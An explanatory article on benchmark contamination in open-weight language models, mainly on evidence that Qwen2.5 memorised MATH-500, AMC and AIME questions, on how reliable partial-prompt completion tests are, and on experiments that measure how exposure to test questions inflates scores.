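# Benchmark contamination and memorised reasoning in open-weight language models

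## What is benchmark contamination, and why are open-weight models exposed to it?

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers and a rule for marking them. Benchmark contamination occurs when a language model's training data includes problems from a benchmark that researchers later use to test it, or material equivalent to those problems. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and researchers rely on them to judge whether a new training method works. If the training data contained the answers, a high score may come from recall and be poor evidence of the model's ability to solve such problems. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) gives the example of two students whose identical exam scores of 92% don't reveal that one reasoned through every question and the other had prior access to the answer key.

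The problem is especially awkward for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Much published research uses these models, but most of their developers don't release the training data. The best-known families are Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Llama, from Meta. Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, is fully open, meaning that its developers publish the training data as well as the parameters.

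### What a score estimates

A model's score on a benchmark of thirty competition problems is meant to estimate how often it would solve problems of that kind that its training did not include. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, describes test items as in effect a sample from a much larger set of possible items. A small sample gives a rough estimate. If a model's true success rate is 50% and the problems are drawn at random, the standard error is about 2 percentage points on a 500-problem test and about 9 on a 30-problem test. Contamination causes a different kind of error, which mostly raises scores and which a longer test does not remove.

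The standard protection against contamination is to keep test data out of training data. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt observes that the rule in statistics was to lock test sets in a vault, but machine-learning practitioners put them on the internet. This did limited harm while each model trained on one curated dataset. Language models, however, train on a large part of the public web, where the test sets are posted.

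### How test questions enter the training data

Models are trained in stages, and test questions can enter the training data at any of them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for one model family. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across as many as 5.9 trillion tokens, largely of crawled text. Benchmarks mostly enter the data at this stage by accident. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual sources as benchmark files in code repositories and the blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups that discuss the problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that some repositories on GitHub, the code-sharing site, store the questions next to the official solutions.

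Removing a benchmark's original file from a crawl does not prevent contamination, because people quickly copy new benchmarks into other repositories, forums and derivative datasets, according to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026). *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a tool for exact text search, reports contamination in 27.7% of the entries in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice knowledge test, and 32.6% of those in ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, when checked against a single web corpus, DCLM-baseline. Neither is a mathematics benchmark, but mathematics problems are also published on the web.

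Midtraining follows. It is a shorter run, 100 billion tokens for Olmo 3, on data chosen to strengthen particular skills such as code and mathematics. The Olmo team included instructions and worked reasoning in this stage to prepare the model for later ones. A further run of 50 or 100 billion tokens then trains the model on long documents. The result is a base model, which has only learned to predict text, though some of that text closely resembles exam answers.

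Post-training turns the base model into one that follows instructions or reasons at length. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. Preference tuning often follows, using pairs of responses with one marked as better. Developers take much of this material from public collections, some of which contain test items. For *Tulu 3* (2024), an earlier post-training recipe, the Allen Institute removed 11.3% of NuminaMath-TIR, a collection of mathematics problems with solutions, because it overlapped with the MATH benchmark. Screening can still miss test items. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, word for word in the reinforcement-learning data for Olmo 3's Instruct models. The Olmo team, which reports ZebraLogic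 scores, screens its data for test items and has since fixed the error. Some practitioners also include test items on purpose to climb a leaderboard, but the Olmo contamination could have happened by accident.

Synthetic data, which is training text written by another model, is a less obvious route to contamination. A developer can ask a model for new questions patterned on a benchmark without copying its questions. The Tulu team openly did something close to this. It started with 33 handwritten examples and used GPT-4o to generate instructions covering the 25 types of constraint in IFEval, a test of instruction following. This produced 29,980 training pairs. When the team left out this set and similar synthetic sets for mathematics and code, the smaller Tulu model's IFEval score after fine-tuning fell from 72.8 to 53.6. Teaching a model to obey constraints is a reasonable aim, but training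 on the types IFEval uses also prepares the model for that test, so its score reflects both a general ability to follow constraints and practice for the test.

The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, a name that *Tulu 3* introduced. The model writes several attempts at a problem with a known answer. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In the version Wu and colleagues use, the training step then makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If three of eight attempts are correct, for example, those three become more likely. Because the program checks only the final answer, an attempt that recalls the answer gets the same reward as one that derives it.

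### Copies, near-copies and practice

Spiesberger and colleagues call a training text an exact duplicate when it contains a test item word for word, apart from formatting. A semantic duplicate is worded differently but has the same logical core, so a model that learns to solve it can also solve the test item. In one of their examples, a test item from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks, asks for a function that flattens a nested list (turns a list containing other lists into one plain list). The training text, from Olmo 3's midtraining data, is a function that does the same job with different variable names and a different method. A search for shared strings of words would probably miss it, and a model that had learned from it could solve the test item with little reasoning.

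Programmers flatten lists all the time, so that text could have been written without copying MBPP. For such cases, Angulo and colleagues suggest asking whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure. It would have prevented exposure to a verbatim copy, a translation or a paraphrase, but not to a function that somebody wrote independently.

In an even looser form of exposure, the training data holds many problems of a benchmark's type but none that gives away a particular item. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) compare a hypothetical model whose training included only 3 questions in the style of GSM8K, a set of school word problems, with one whose training included 10,000. The first model may need real multi-step reasoning to solve the next question, while the second can sometimes just complete a familiar pattern, which they liken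 to muscle memory.

This thought experiment involved no measurements, but it shows why memorisation and reasoning are a matter of degree. Memorisation here means producing an answer by recalling a training item instead of using a method that works on new items. At one extreme, a model repeats a stored solution and fails once the numbers change. At the other, it builds a solution to a quite unfamiliar problem. Most cases lie in between, combining, say, a half-remembered trick with some fresh arithmetic, and no count between 3 and 10,000 marks the point where one becomes the other. Students also drill past papers, which isn't considered cheating, but it is a problem when someone presents the result as evidence of general reasoning ability.

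### The mathematics tests and how researchers mark them

Most of the evidence on contamination in Qwen concerns a handful of mathematics tests, which suit RLVR because a program can check their answers.

| Test | Problems | Contents and date |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | Random subset of the test set of MATH (2021), a collection of competition problems |
| AMC | 83 | American Mathematics Competitions, AMC 12 papers of 2022 and 2023 |
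| AIME 2024 | 30 | American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a harder contest, 2024 papers |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | The same contest, 2025 papers |
| AIME 2026 | 30 | The same contest, 2026 papers |
| MinervaMath | 272 | University-level quantitative problems (2022) |
| LiveMathBench | 100 | Version of May 2025 |

Several of these benchmarks use problems that were public before they became tests for language models. MATH drew its problems from contests including the AMC and the AIME, and each came with a full solution. OpenAI researchers later moved 4,500 of its test problems into their training pool and kept the remaining 500 for evaluation, according to systems-analysis.ru's *MATH 500*. The 83 AMC problems come from a public wiki, according to the dataset's page, *aimo-validation-amc*. The dataset converts multiple-choice questions into ones with integer answers, and uses contests from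 after 2021 to avoid overlap with MATH's training problems. Some research papers use a 40-problem AMC set instead, so two "AMC" scores are not always comparable.

A year's AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points and luck can change a score considerably. How much it does depends on how the model produces its answers. At every step, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling picks one at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often sampling picks less likely tokens. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each with different random seeds. Scores varied with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, and the variation was largest on the small AIME and AMC sets.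 They recommend averaging at least ten runs. Greedy decoding may not remove all the variation, since *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) notes that outputs can vary even at a temperature of zero.

Papers therefore often report Avg@k, the average accuracy over k sampled answers per problem, and sometimes Pass@k, the share of problems on which at least one of the k answers is right. The two scores can rank evaluations differently. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), three evaluations of a small Qwen3 model on AIME 2026 gave Avg@8 scores of 35.0, 35.8 and 33.3, and Pass@8 scores of 53.3, 56.7 and 66.7, respectively. The evaluation with the lowest Avg@8 had the highest Pass@8.

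Prompt formatting also affects benchmark scores. Post-training teaches a model to use a chat template, a fixed set of markers that shows where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Base models have had little or no training on it. Wu and colleagues found that the official template sharply lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5 base models on MATH-500. Testing a base model with the template can therefore understate its ability and overstate the gains from later training.

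### The arithmetic of an inflated score

Suppose that a share *c* of a test's items was in the training data, and that the model answers those with accuracy *m* and the rest with accuracy *p*. Its score is then

score = (1 − *c*)*p* + *cm*

and the inflation, the amount by which the score exceeds *p*, is *c*(*m* − *p*). Take a model that solves half of all new problems, so *p* = 0.50. If 30% of the items were exposed and it gets 90% of those right, the score is 0.70 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.62. On a 500-problem test that means 175 correct answers out of 350 unexposed problems and 135 out of 150 exposed ones. The inflation is 12 points, enough to put this model ahead of an uncontaminated rival that truly solves 60%.

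Exposure of 60% of the items with an accuracy of 70% on them also gives 0.62, so we cannot tell from the score alone how it came about. The same exposure also helps some models less than others. A model that already solves 85% of new problems would gain only 1.5 points from the first scenario. Exposure may not help at all, because a model may retain nothing from a page that appeared once among trillions of tokens, in which case *m* equals *p*.

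The formula also relies on two assumptions that can fail in real tests. The first is that exposed and unexposed items are equally hard, although famous problems may be both easier and more widely copied. The second is that exposure does not affect accuracy on the other items. Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on duplicates of some items can raise scores on the rest of the same benchmark, so the unexposed items are not always a clean baseline.

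### Why open weights matter

There is no reason to think that open-weight models are more contaminated than closed ones, whose developers also train on the web, but outsiders can examine open-weight models more closely. Anyone with the hardware can give a base model the first part of a test question, without the chat template, and check whether it completes the question word for word. Wu and colleagues did this and found that Qwen2.5 could often complete MATH-500 questions. A downloaded model also doesn't change, so researchers can later test it on problems written after its training cutoff, the date after which no new text entered its training data.

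Many researchers also build on open-weight models developed by others. In 2025, Hochlehnert and colleagues listed 21 open-weight reasoning models, most of them from teams outside Alibaba. All 21 derive from Qwen2.5, either directly or through a DeepSeek model built on it. A problem with one model family's results on one set of tests can therefore appear in dozens of papers as evidence about training methods in general. Ettinger and colleagues raised a similar concern in late 2025, writing that all the leading open work on RLVR starts from models whose pretraining and midtraining data remain undisclosed.

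A researcher who suspects that a test question leaked into Olmo 3's training data can search the data for it. Qwen's developers have not published their training data, so researchers have to look for evidence of a leak in the model's behaviour.

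## Did Qwen2.5 memorise the public mathematics benchmarks?

The main behavioural evidence comes from the partial-prompt test, in which a model sees the beginning of a question and has to write the rest. Wu and colleagues ran it on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 in July 2025 and published the results at the AAAI conference in March 2026. One Qwen2.5 model completed more than half of the questions in MATH-500 word for word. Memorisation could explain why, that summer, Qwen2.5's scores rose even when training rewarded its answers at random. Other researchers repeated the test, and in November 2026 an audit measured how often it gives wrong results. The main finding about Qwen2.5 holds up, but some common ways of scoring the test are unreliable.

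### How the partial-prompt test works

Wu and colleagues cut each question at 40%, 60% or 80% of its length and gave the model only the first part, as plain text without a chat template. The model continued the text by greedy decoding, and they compared its continuation with the actual rest of the question.

Exact match (EM) is the share of questions for which the model reproduces the missing text exactly. ROUGE-L is more lenient. It uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has *L* words, the true remainder has *n* words and the continuation has *m*, the usual formula is

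ROUGE-L = 2*L* / (*n* + *m*)

which runs from 0 for no shared words to 1 for identical texts. Wu and colleagues also report partial-prompt answer accuracy, which ignores the wording and counts how often the continuation contains the correct final answer.

One MATH-500 question asks how many whole numbers *n* above 1 make 2^24 a perfect *n*th power. The answer is 7, because *n* must divide 24, and 24 has seven divisors greater than 1. Wu and colleagues gave the models only its opening words, "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question verbatim, worked through a solution and answered 7. Llama3.1-8B invented a different multiple-choice question about divisors and answered 16. Nothing in the opening words suggests 2^24, so Qwen2.5-7B is very unlikely to have guessed it.

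The same question shows that a completion can get a high ROUGE-L score and still change the problem. A model that wrote 2^20 in place of 2^24 would match eight of the nine missing words and score 0.89, but the answer to the resulting question would be 5.

With 60% of each question as the prompt, the results were as follows (in %):

| Model | MATH-500, EM | AIME 2025, EM | LiveMathBench, EM | MATH-500, correct answer from 60% of the question | MATH-500, correct answer from the full question |
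|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6 | 0 | 0 | 53.6 | 72.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2 | 0 | 0 | 30.8 | 67.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 | 1.6 |

All three are base models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B with extra pretraining on mathematics, completed 273 of the 500 questions exactly. When given only 40% of each question, it still completed 39.2% of them. The rate fell to zero on AIME 2025 and this version of LiveMathBench, which both appeared after the Qwen2.5 models. If Qwen2.5 were just guessing how mathematicians phrase things, it should have completed at least a few of the new questions too.

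A benchmark's age alone doesn't predict whether a model can recite it. When given the first 60% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 42.2% of the AMC questions and 20% of those in AIME 2024, but only 0.4% of those in MinervaMath, which dates from 2022. MinervaMath questions may have fewer copies on the web, or Qwen's training data may not have included those copies.

### Recalling a question and recalling its answer

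The answer figures overstate the case for contamination, though they look even more striking than the completion figures, at 53.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 2.4% for Llama3.1-8B. Llama3.1-8B correctly answered only 1.6% of the *full* questions under the same conditions, and a model that can't answer a full question won't answer it from a fragment. The 1.6% also understates Llama's ability. Llama3.1-8B scored 20.3% on MATH when Qwen's own developers gave it four worked examples before each question (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*).

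Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, the post-trained version, makes a better comparison. It answered 43.6% of the full MATH-500 questions and 15.0% of those cut at 60%, so it kept about 34% of its full-question accuracy. Some of that 15% must come from questions whose last words add little, and from lucky matches, since the marking checks only the final answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept far more of its accuracy, about three quarters. Among the post-trained Qwen models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept 43% and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct kept 38%, both close to Llama's figure. On this measure, then, the evidence that Qwen2.5 memorised the benchmark comes mostly from its base models.

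The AIME 2024 results show most clearly that a model can reproduce questions it can't answer. Given the first 80% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 17 of the 30 exactly (56.7%). Given the full questions, it answered only 4 correctly (13.3%), so it failed to answer at least 13 of the questions it had completed. It also answered 4 correctly from each of the shorter prefixes. It may have memorised four questions together with their solutions, but the published figures don't show whether it answered the same four each time.

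On AMC, Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 44 of 83 questions when given the full text and 36 when given only the first 40% of each question. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 18 to 2. Qwen's small drop is hard to explain unless the model could supply the missing text or the answers from memory.

Even then, a model that completes a fragment and answers correctly might have recalled only the rest of the question and then solved it. Wu and colleagues print a case from AIME 2024 that looks like this. The question asks for the largest possible real part of (75 + 117*i*)*z* + (96 + 144*i*)/*z*, where *z* is a complex number with |*z*| = 4. Given the text up to "(75 + 117*i*)", Qwen2.5-7B supplied the second term and the condition on *z*, neither of which it could have deduced. It then set *z* = 4*e*^(*iθ*), reduced the real part to 324 cos *θ* − 432 sin *θ*, and took the square root of 324² + 432²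 to reach the correct answer, 540. It also got the imaginary part wrong, writing 336 cos *θ* where the terms add up to 504 cos *θ*. This error doesn't affect the answer, but a straight copy of a published solution would probably not contain it.

That output and several others include Python code followed by a printed result, although the model could not run code. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the training data held benchmark questions alongside detailed solutions. The model could also have learned this format from other mathematics text. Yang and colleagues describe using earlier Qwen models to write large amounts of synthetic mathematics for pretraining, so solutions in a uniform style need not come from pages about the benchmark.

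### Earlier audits, repeat tests and the developer's account

Two 2024 audits had already raised suspicions about earlier Qwen models, which makes the Qwen2.5 result less surprising. In April, *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested 31 models on GSM8K and MATH, checking whether each could predict the next five tokens at all five points selected in each question and solution. Qwen-1.8B, a small first-generation model, did so for 223 items in the GSM8K training set, 67 in the MATH training set and 25 in the MATH test set. Developers may legitimately train on a benchmark's training set, so only the 25 test items point to a leak, and they are less than 1% of the 3,000 test items sampled. Later that year, *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* compared the probabilities that 31 open models gave to multiple-choice questions with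 the options in different orders, and ranked the Qwen family highest for leakage across four benchmarks.

At least two groups have since repeated the partial-prompt test. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) got lower figures from the same design in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. At a 60% prefix of MATH-500, EM was 41.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 18.0% for Qwen2.5-7B, against 3.0% for a small Llama 3 model. A drop from 54.6% to 41.2% is large for a test with greedy decoding. It suggests that the result depends quite a lot on details such as where exactly the cut falls and how the program compares formulas, and that the first figure is not reliable to the decimal place. But the pattern was the same, and EM on AIME 2025 was again zero at this prefix for every Qwen2.5 model they tested.

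Tu and colleagues also tested larger models, and EM on MATH-500 rose from 18.0% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to 27.0% for the 14-billion and 41.2% for the 32-billion. Larger models generally memorise more but also predict text better, so Tu and colleagues ran a control on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Given the first 60% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 0.7% of them and the Llama model 2.1%. Qwen therefore has no general ability to complete questions. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the control can't rule out an ability to complete mathematics questions, which follow more regular patterns. The zero on AIME 2025 is better evidence against that.

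Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, ran the test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo 2 7B. They too found recall in the Qwen model, while the other two completed few questions and did no better with longer prefixes. Unlike Wu and colleagues, they class MinervaMath as contaminated, largely because Qwen's score on it changed so much after training with faulty rewards. Both Wu and Tu report near-zero EM on that benchmark, which gives no support for verbatim memorisation.

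Qwen's developers tried to keep MATH out of the training data. Yang and colleagues describe a filter that removed a training text if it shared a run of 13 tokens with a test item and their longest common subsequence exceeded 60% of the length. They name GSM8K and MATH as the benchmarks used to filter pretraining data, and they checked post-training data against a longer list that included AMC 2023 and AIME 2024. On this account, AMC and AIME questions could have stayed in the pretraining data, which would fit the recall that Wu and colleagues found.

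The recall of MATH-500 is harder to reconcile with the filter. Copies with altered notation might have escaped it. Some could also have come from the pretraining data of the general Qwen2.5 models, on which the developers built Qwen2.5-Math. But that earlier data can't fully explain the recall, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B recalled more than twice as many questions as Qwen2.5-7B. The extra mathematics training, on over a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code repositories and synthetic problems, must have added copies or strengthened the memory of existing ones.

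The developers have also argued that overlap does little harm. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), which covers the previous generation, reports that scores stayed consistent after they removed every test item that shared 13 tokens in a row with the training data. They suggested that many matches are common code snippets and equations that give no advantage. The check is reasonable, but it did not test Qwen2.5 and would miss reworded copies of test items.

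### How often the test raises a false alarm

A model can correctly finish a question it has never seen if the ending is obvious. In *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026), Anand, a researcher at Meta, tested how often this happens with seven post-trained models: two Qwen2.5-Instruct models, two Qwen3 models, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and two R1-Distill models, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math base models. Anand followed Wu and colleagues' protocol, cutting questions off after 40%, 60% and 80% of their words, and flagged a question if the completion's ROUGE-L score reached 0.75, a threshold Xu and colleagues also used.

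To find false alarms, Anand needed questions the models could not have memorised, and used the 60 problems of AIME 2025 and AIME 2026. All seven models came out before the 2026 contest. The models are more likely to have seen the 2025 problems, because Qwen3 and Olmo 3 came out after that contest and similar versions of several problems were online before it, so Anand also reports results for AIME 2026 alone.

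Before the main experiment, Anand registered four predictions about the results at a 60% prefix:

- Every model would have a higher flag rate on MATH-500 questions with 8 or fewer missing words than on those with 15 or more, and for Olmo 3 the rate would be at least three times as high. This held.
- At least 30% of flags would disappear after a correction for stock phrases that many questions share. This failed, as only 21% did.
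- No model would exactly complete more than one of the 30 AIME 2026 problems. This held, and in fact none completed any.
- Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct would still have more flags than Olmo-3-7B-Instruct after the same correction. This held, at 19.6% against 6.0%.

Flag rates were higher when less text was missing. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the flag rate on MATH-500 was 31.5% when 8 or fewer words were missing and 5.5% when 25 or more were. In the three families other than Qwen2.5-Instruct, it fell to zero for the longest endings. MATH-500 questions are often short, so a cut at 60% removes 8 words or fewer from 36% of them, and a cut at 80% does so for 73%. These short endings accounted for 49% to 73% of all flags, depending on the model.

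The failed prediction helps to explain why. Anand had expected stock phrases to cause many of the flags, and such phrases are common: "Express your answer as a common fraction" occurs 6,519 times in Olmo 2's training data. The correction compared each continuation with the endings of *other* questions of similar length, and kept a flag only if the continuation matched its own question's ending much better. Most flags survived, so stock phrases did not explain most of them. In many cases the beginning of the question made its ending predictable, for instance because the last words repeated a quantity that the question had already defined.

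On the AIME problems, exact match produced no false alarms at 40% or 60%. The ROUGE-L threshold flagged 2.1% of model–problem pairs at 60%, and for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it flagged 4 of the 60 problems. At 80%, the false-alarm rate rose to 13.1% for ROUGE-L and 8.6% for exact match. On AIME 2026 alone, the exact-match rate was 6.2%. AIME problems typically end with a short request such as "Find *m* + *n*", and at 80% that request is often the only missing text.

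Wu and colleagues found that, given the first 80% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B exactly completed 5 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, which it could not have seen, and Llama3.1-8B completed 3. Perhaps 3 to 5 of Qwen's 17 completions on AIME 2024 were therefore lucky too. The remaining excess is still large, but the 56.7% completion rate is a poor estimate of how much of the contest the model had memorised.

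### Separating memory from predictability

If an ending is easy to predict, models from different developers should all predict it. Anand used this to calibrate the test. A flag counts as *specific* to a model only if its own ROUGE-L is at least 0.75 and the median score of models from the other families on the same question is below 0.5. At a 60% prefix of MATH-500, this gave the following rates (in %):

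| Model | Flags, 8 or fewer words missing | Flags, 25 or more words missing | Flags, all questions | Specific flags | EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.5 | 5.5 | 22.6 | 11.4 | 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 20.2 | 3.6 | 14.6 | 5.8 | 4.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 15.7 | 0 | 9.8 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 9.6 | 0 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 17.4 | 0 | 9.4 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
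| Qwen3-1.7B | 13.5 | 0 | 6.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 11.8 | 0 | 8.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

Calibration removed about half of the flags for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and most of them for the other six models. The specific rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was steady across prefixes, at 9.8%, 11.4% and 12.0% for cuts at 40%, 60% and 80%, while its uncorrected rate climbed from 13.0% to 35.8%. If the model had memorised particular questions, the specific rate should stay steady, because memorisation doesn't depend much on how easy the last few words are to predict. Models outside the Qwen2.5-Instruct family stayed between 0.2% and 3.4% at every prefix.

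The 10–12% figure may be too low. Four of the five comparison models for Qwen2.5 are Qwen models or descend from one, and Wu and colleagues also found recall in Qwen3's base models. If three or more of the comparison models had memorised the same question, the calibration would class its ending as predictable and discard the flag. A comparison with Llama, Gemma and other unrelated models would avoid this problem.

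### Contamination that the test misses

A model can also pass the test even though its training data contained the benchmark. The R1-Distill models are the most suggestive case. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B exactly completed 54.6% of MATH-500 questions, while R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made from it, completed 2.6%. Fine-tuning seems to have stopped the model from reciting the questions, but the model may still benefit from having learned their solutions. Anand treats this result as consistent with missed contamination but not as proof of it, since nobody has measured how much of the benefit remains.

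Ordinary post-training has a similar but milder effect. The Qwen2.5-7B base model completed 21.2% or 18.0% of MATH-500 questions, depending on the experiment, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct completed 10.4% in Tu and colleagues' tests and 8.8% in Anand's.

Olmo's training data is public, so researchers can check it directly for benchmark questions. The Olmo 3 team removed benchmark matches, including MATH, from the midtraining and post-training data but not from the pretraining data. No search index of the full Olmo 3 data exists, so Anand searched Olmo 2's data for a 15-word passage from the middle of each MATH-500 question. Of the 346 questions long enough for this, 183 (52.9%) had a match. With a 25-word passage, 77 of 219 (35.2%) did. Only 8.1% of the 15-word passages occurred in the web corpus DCLM-baseline, so most of the exposure came from mathematics-focused data.

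Anand's test did not flag Olmo 3 more often on questions with this exposure. At a 60% prefix, it flagged 1 of the 28 questions whose passage occurred in DCLM-baseline, and 16 of the 163 whose passage occurred in neither collection. If the flags reflected memory, the first group should have had the higher rate, so predictable endings are a better explanation.

Olmo 2 may be a clearer example of contamination that a completion test missed. Yan and colleagues concluded that it had no prior contamination because it completed few benchmark questions. But Anand searched its training data and found long passages from about half of the MATH-500 questions that could be searched. Either the model saw those passages too rarely to memorise them, or it learned from them without being able to recite them.

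Not all of the passages prove that test questions leaked, because MATH's training set contains near-duplicates of some test questions. In one pair that Yang and colleagues print, Krista doubles the money she puts in her bank every day, and the question is when the total first exceeds $2 in the training version and $5 in the test version. A passage from the middle of the test question would match the training version exactly. A model that had memorised only the training version could also finish the test question with one wrong word out of 27 and score about 0.96 on ROUGE-L, while exact match would correctly reject it.

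Xu and colleagues describe a known leak that a check for exact wording missed. The developers of Aquila2-34B had accidentally trained it on the entire GSM8K test set. The benchmark marks each final answer with a row of hash signs, but Aquila2 consistently predicted the words "The answer is" at that point, presumably because its training copy used a different format. As a result, the model did badly at predicting the benchmark's original text.

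### Which claims about Qwen2.5 survive

Anand recommends cutting questions off at 60% or earlier, withholding at least 15 words or reporting results by length, and using exact match rather than ROUGE-L. Researchers should also test recent problems in the same style, report the false-alarm rate on them, and compare several model families on the same questions. They should treat a negative result as only weak evidence against memorisation.

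The headline result of Wu and colleagues meets most of these conditions. It uses exact match at a 60% prefix, with newer problems and another model family for comparison. Its weak point is the short endings of some MATH-500 questions. AIME problems are usually longer, so a zero rate of false alarms on AIME at 60% doesn't guarantee the same for MATH-500. By Anand's count, 178 MATH-500 questions have 8 or fewer words missing at this cut. Even if Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed every one of them by prediction alone, 95 of its 273 exact completions would remain, all with longer endings. For the lower figure from Tu and colleagues, the same assumption leaves 28 of 206. The assumption is far too harsh, since the five models outside the Qwen2.5-Instruct family in Anand's audit exactly completed only 1.2% to 3.0% of all MATH-500 questions.

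Qwen2.5-Math-7B therefore almost certainly memorised the wording of many MATH-500 questions, probably between a third and a half. The evidence suggests that Qwen2.5-7B memorised a smaller share. Recall of AMC and AIME 2024 questions is also well supported, although these sets are small and the figures from prompts containing the first 80% of a question exaggerate it. For the post-trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the defensible figure is the 10–12% that remained after calibration.

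The evidence that Qwen2.5 memorised the *answers* is weaker. The AMC results are good evidence that memory helped it reach correct answers, but the AIME 2024 results show that it often recalled a question and still got it wrong. The share of MATH-500 questions it could recite therefore doesn't measure how much of its score came from memory. It presumably could have solved many of those questions anyway. The test also shows that Llama and Olmo don't recite these benchmarks as Qwen2.5 does, but they could still be contaminated.

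Anand did not test any base models, although the most striking results concern them. Base models recite more than their post-trained versions, and they could also have a higher false-alarm rate. The only direct evidence on that rate is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did not exactly complete any of the 130 problems in AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench when given the first 60% of each. This would be very unlikely if its false-alarm rate on new problems of that kind were above about 3%. Anand plans to add base models to the audit.

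## How much can exposure to test questions raise a score?

Completion tests can't show how many points leaked questions added to Qwen2.5's scores, but researchers can measure the effect of exposure in models they train themselves. They add test questions to the training data a known number of times, then compare scores with and without exposure. The gain in these experiments ranges from zero to nearly all the points on the test. It depends mainly on the number of copies, the amount of other training text, the size of the model, and whether the test is multiple-choice or requires a written solution.

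### Copies of MATH in small models

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained dozens of models from scratch on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. The models had 34 to 344 million parameters and used Qwen3's architecture. Each trained on 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the amount that makes best use of a fixed computing budget. Extra copies replaced ordinary web text, so the total amount of data stayed the same.

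Under greedy decoding, models trained on up to 10 copies of the 5,000 problems and their solutions solved almost none of the problems, about the same as clean models. At around 100 copies, scores jumped towards 100%. One copy is about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies made up 2% of the largest model's training data and about 20% of the smallest model's.

The team then tested the models on two altered versions of the questions, one with new wording but the same numbers and one with new numbers but the same wording. Accuracy fell to between 0% and 0.04% on both, no better than a clean model. The contaminated models had memorised particular solutions and learned no mathematics that applied to the altered questions. But models this small can barely solve any MATH problems, so the experiment could not show how memory and reasoning combine in a model that has both.

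The project also found a marking error in the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used testing program. Because of the error, MATH's own reference solutions scored only about 70%. The developers fixed it in August 2025, but earlier MATH scores from the affected marking method may be too low.

### What a single copy changes

A model gets no credit for a nearly correct solution, so scores may not reveal slight memorisation. The loss, which is more sensitive, is the average of −ln *p* over the tokens of the reference solution, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A loss of 0.01 corresponds to a typical probability of 99% per token.

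For each number of copies *R*, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to the loss on the test set:

L(*C*, *R*) = E(*R*) + C₀(*R*) · *C*^(−α(*R*))

Here *C* is the computation spent on training, approximately 6 × parameters × tokens. The last term shrinks as *C* grows. C₀ sets its size and α sets how fast it shrinks. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. E fell from 3.594 with no copies to 0.0347 with 316, so the typical probability the model assigned to each token rose from 2.7% to 97%.

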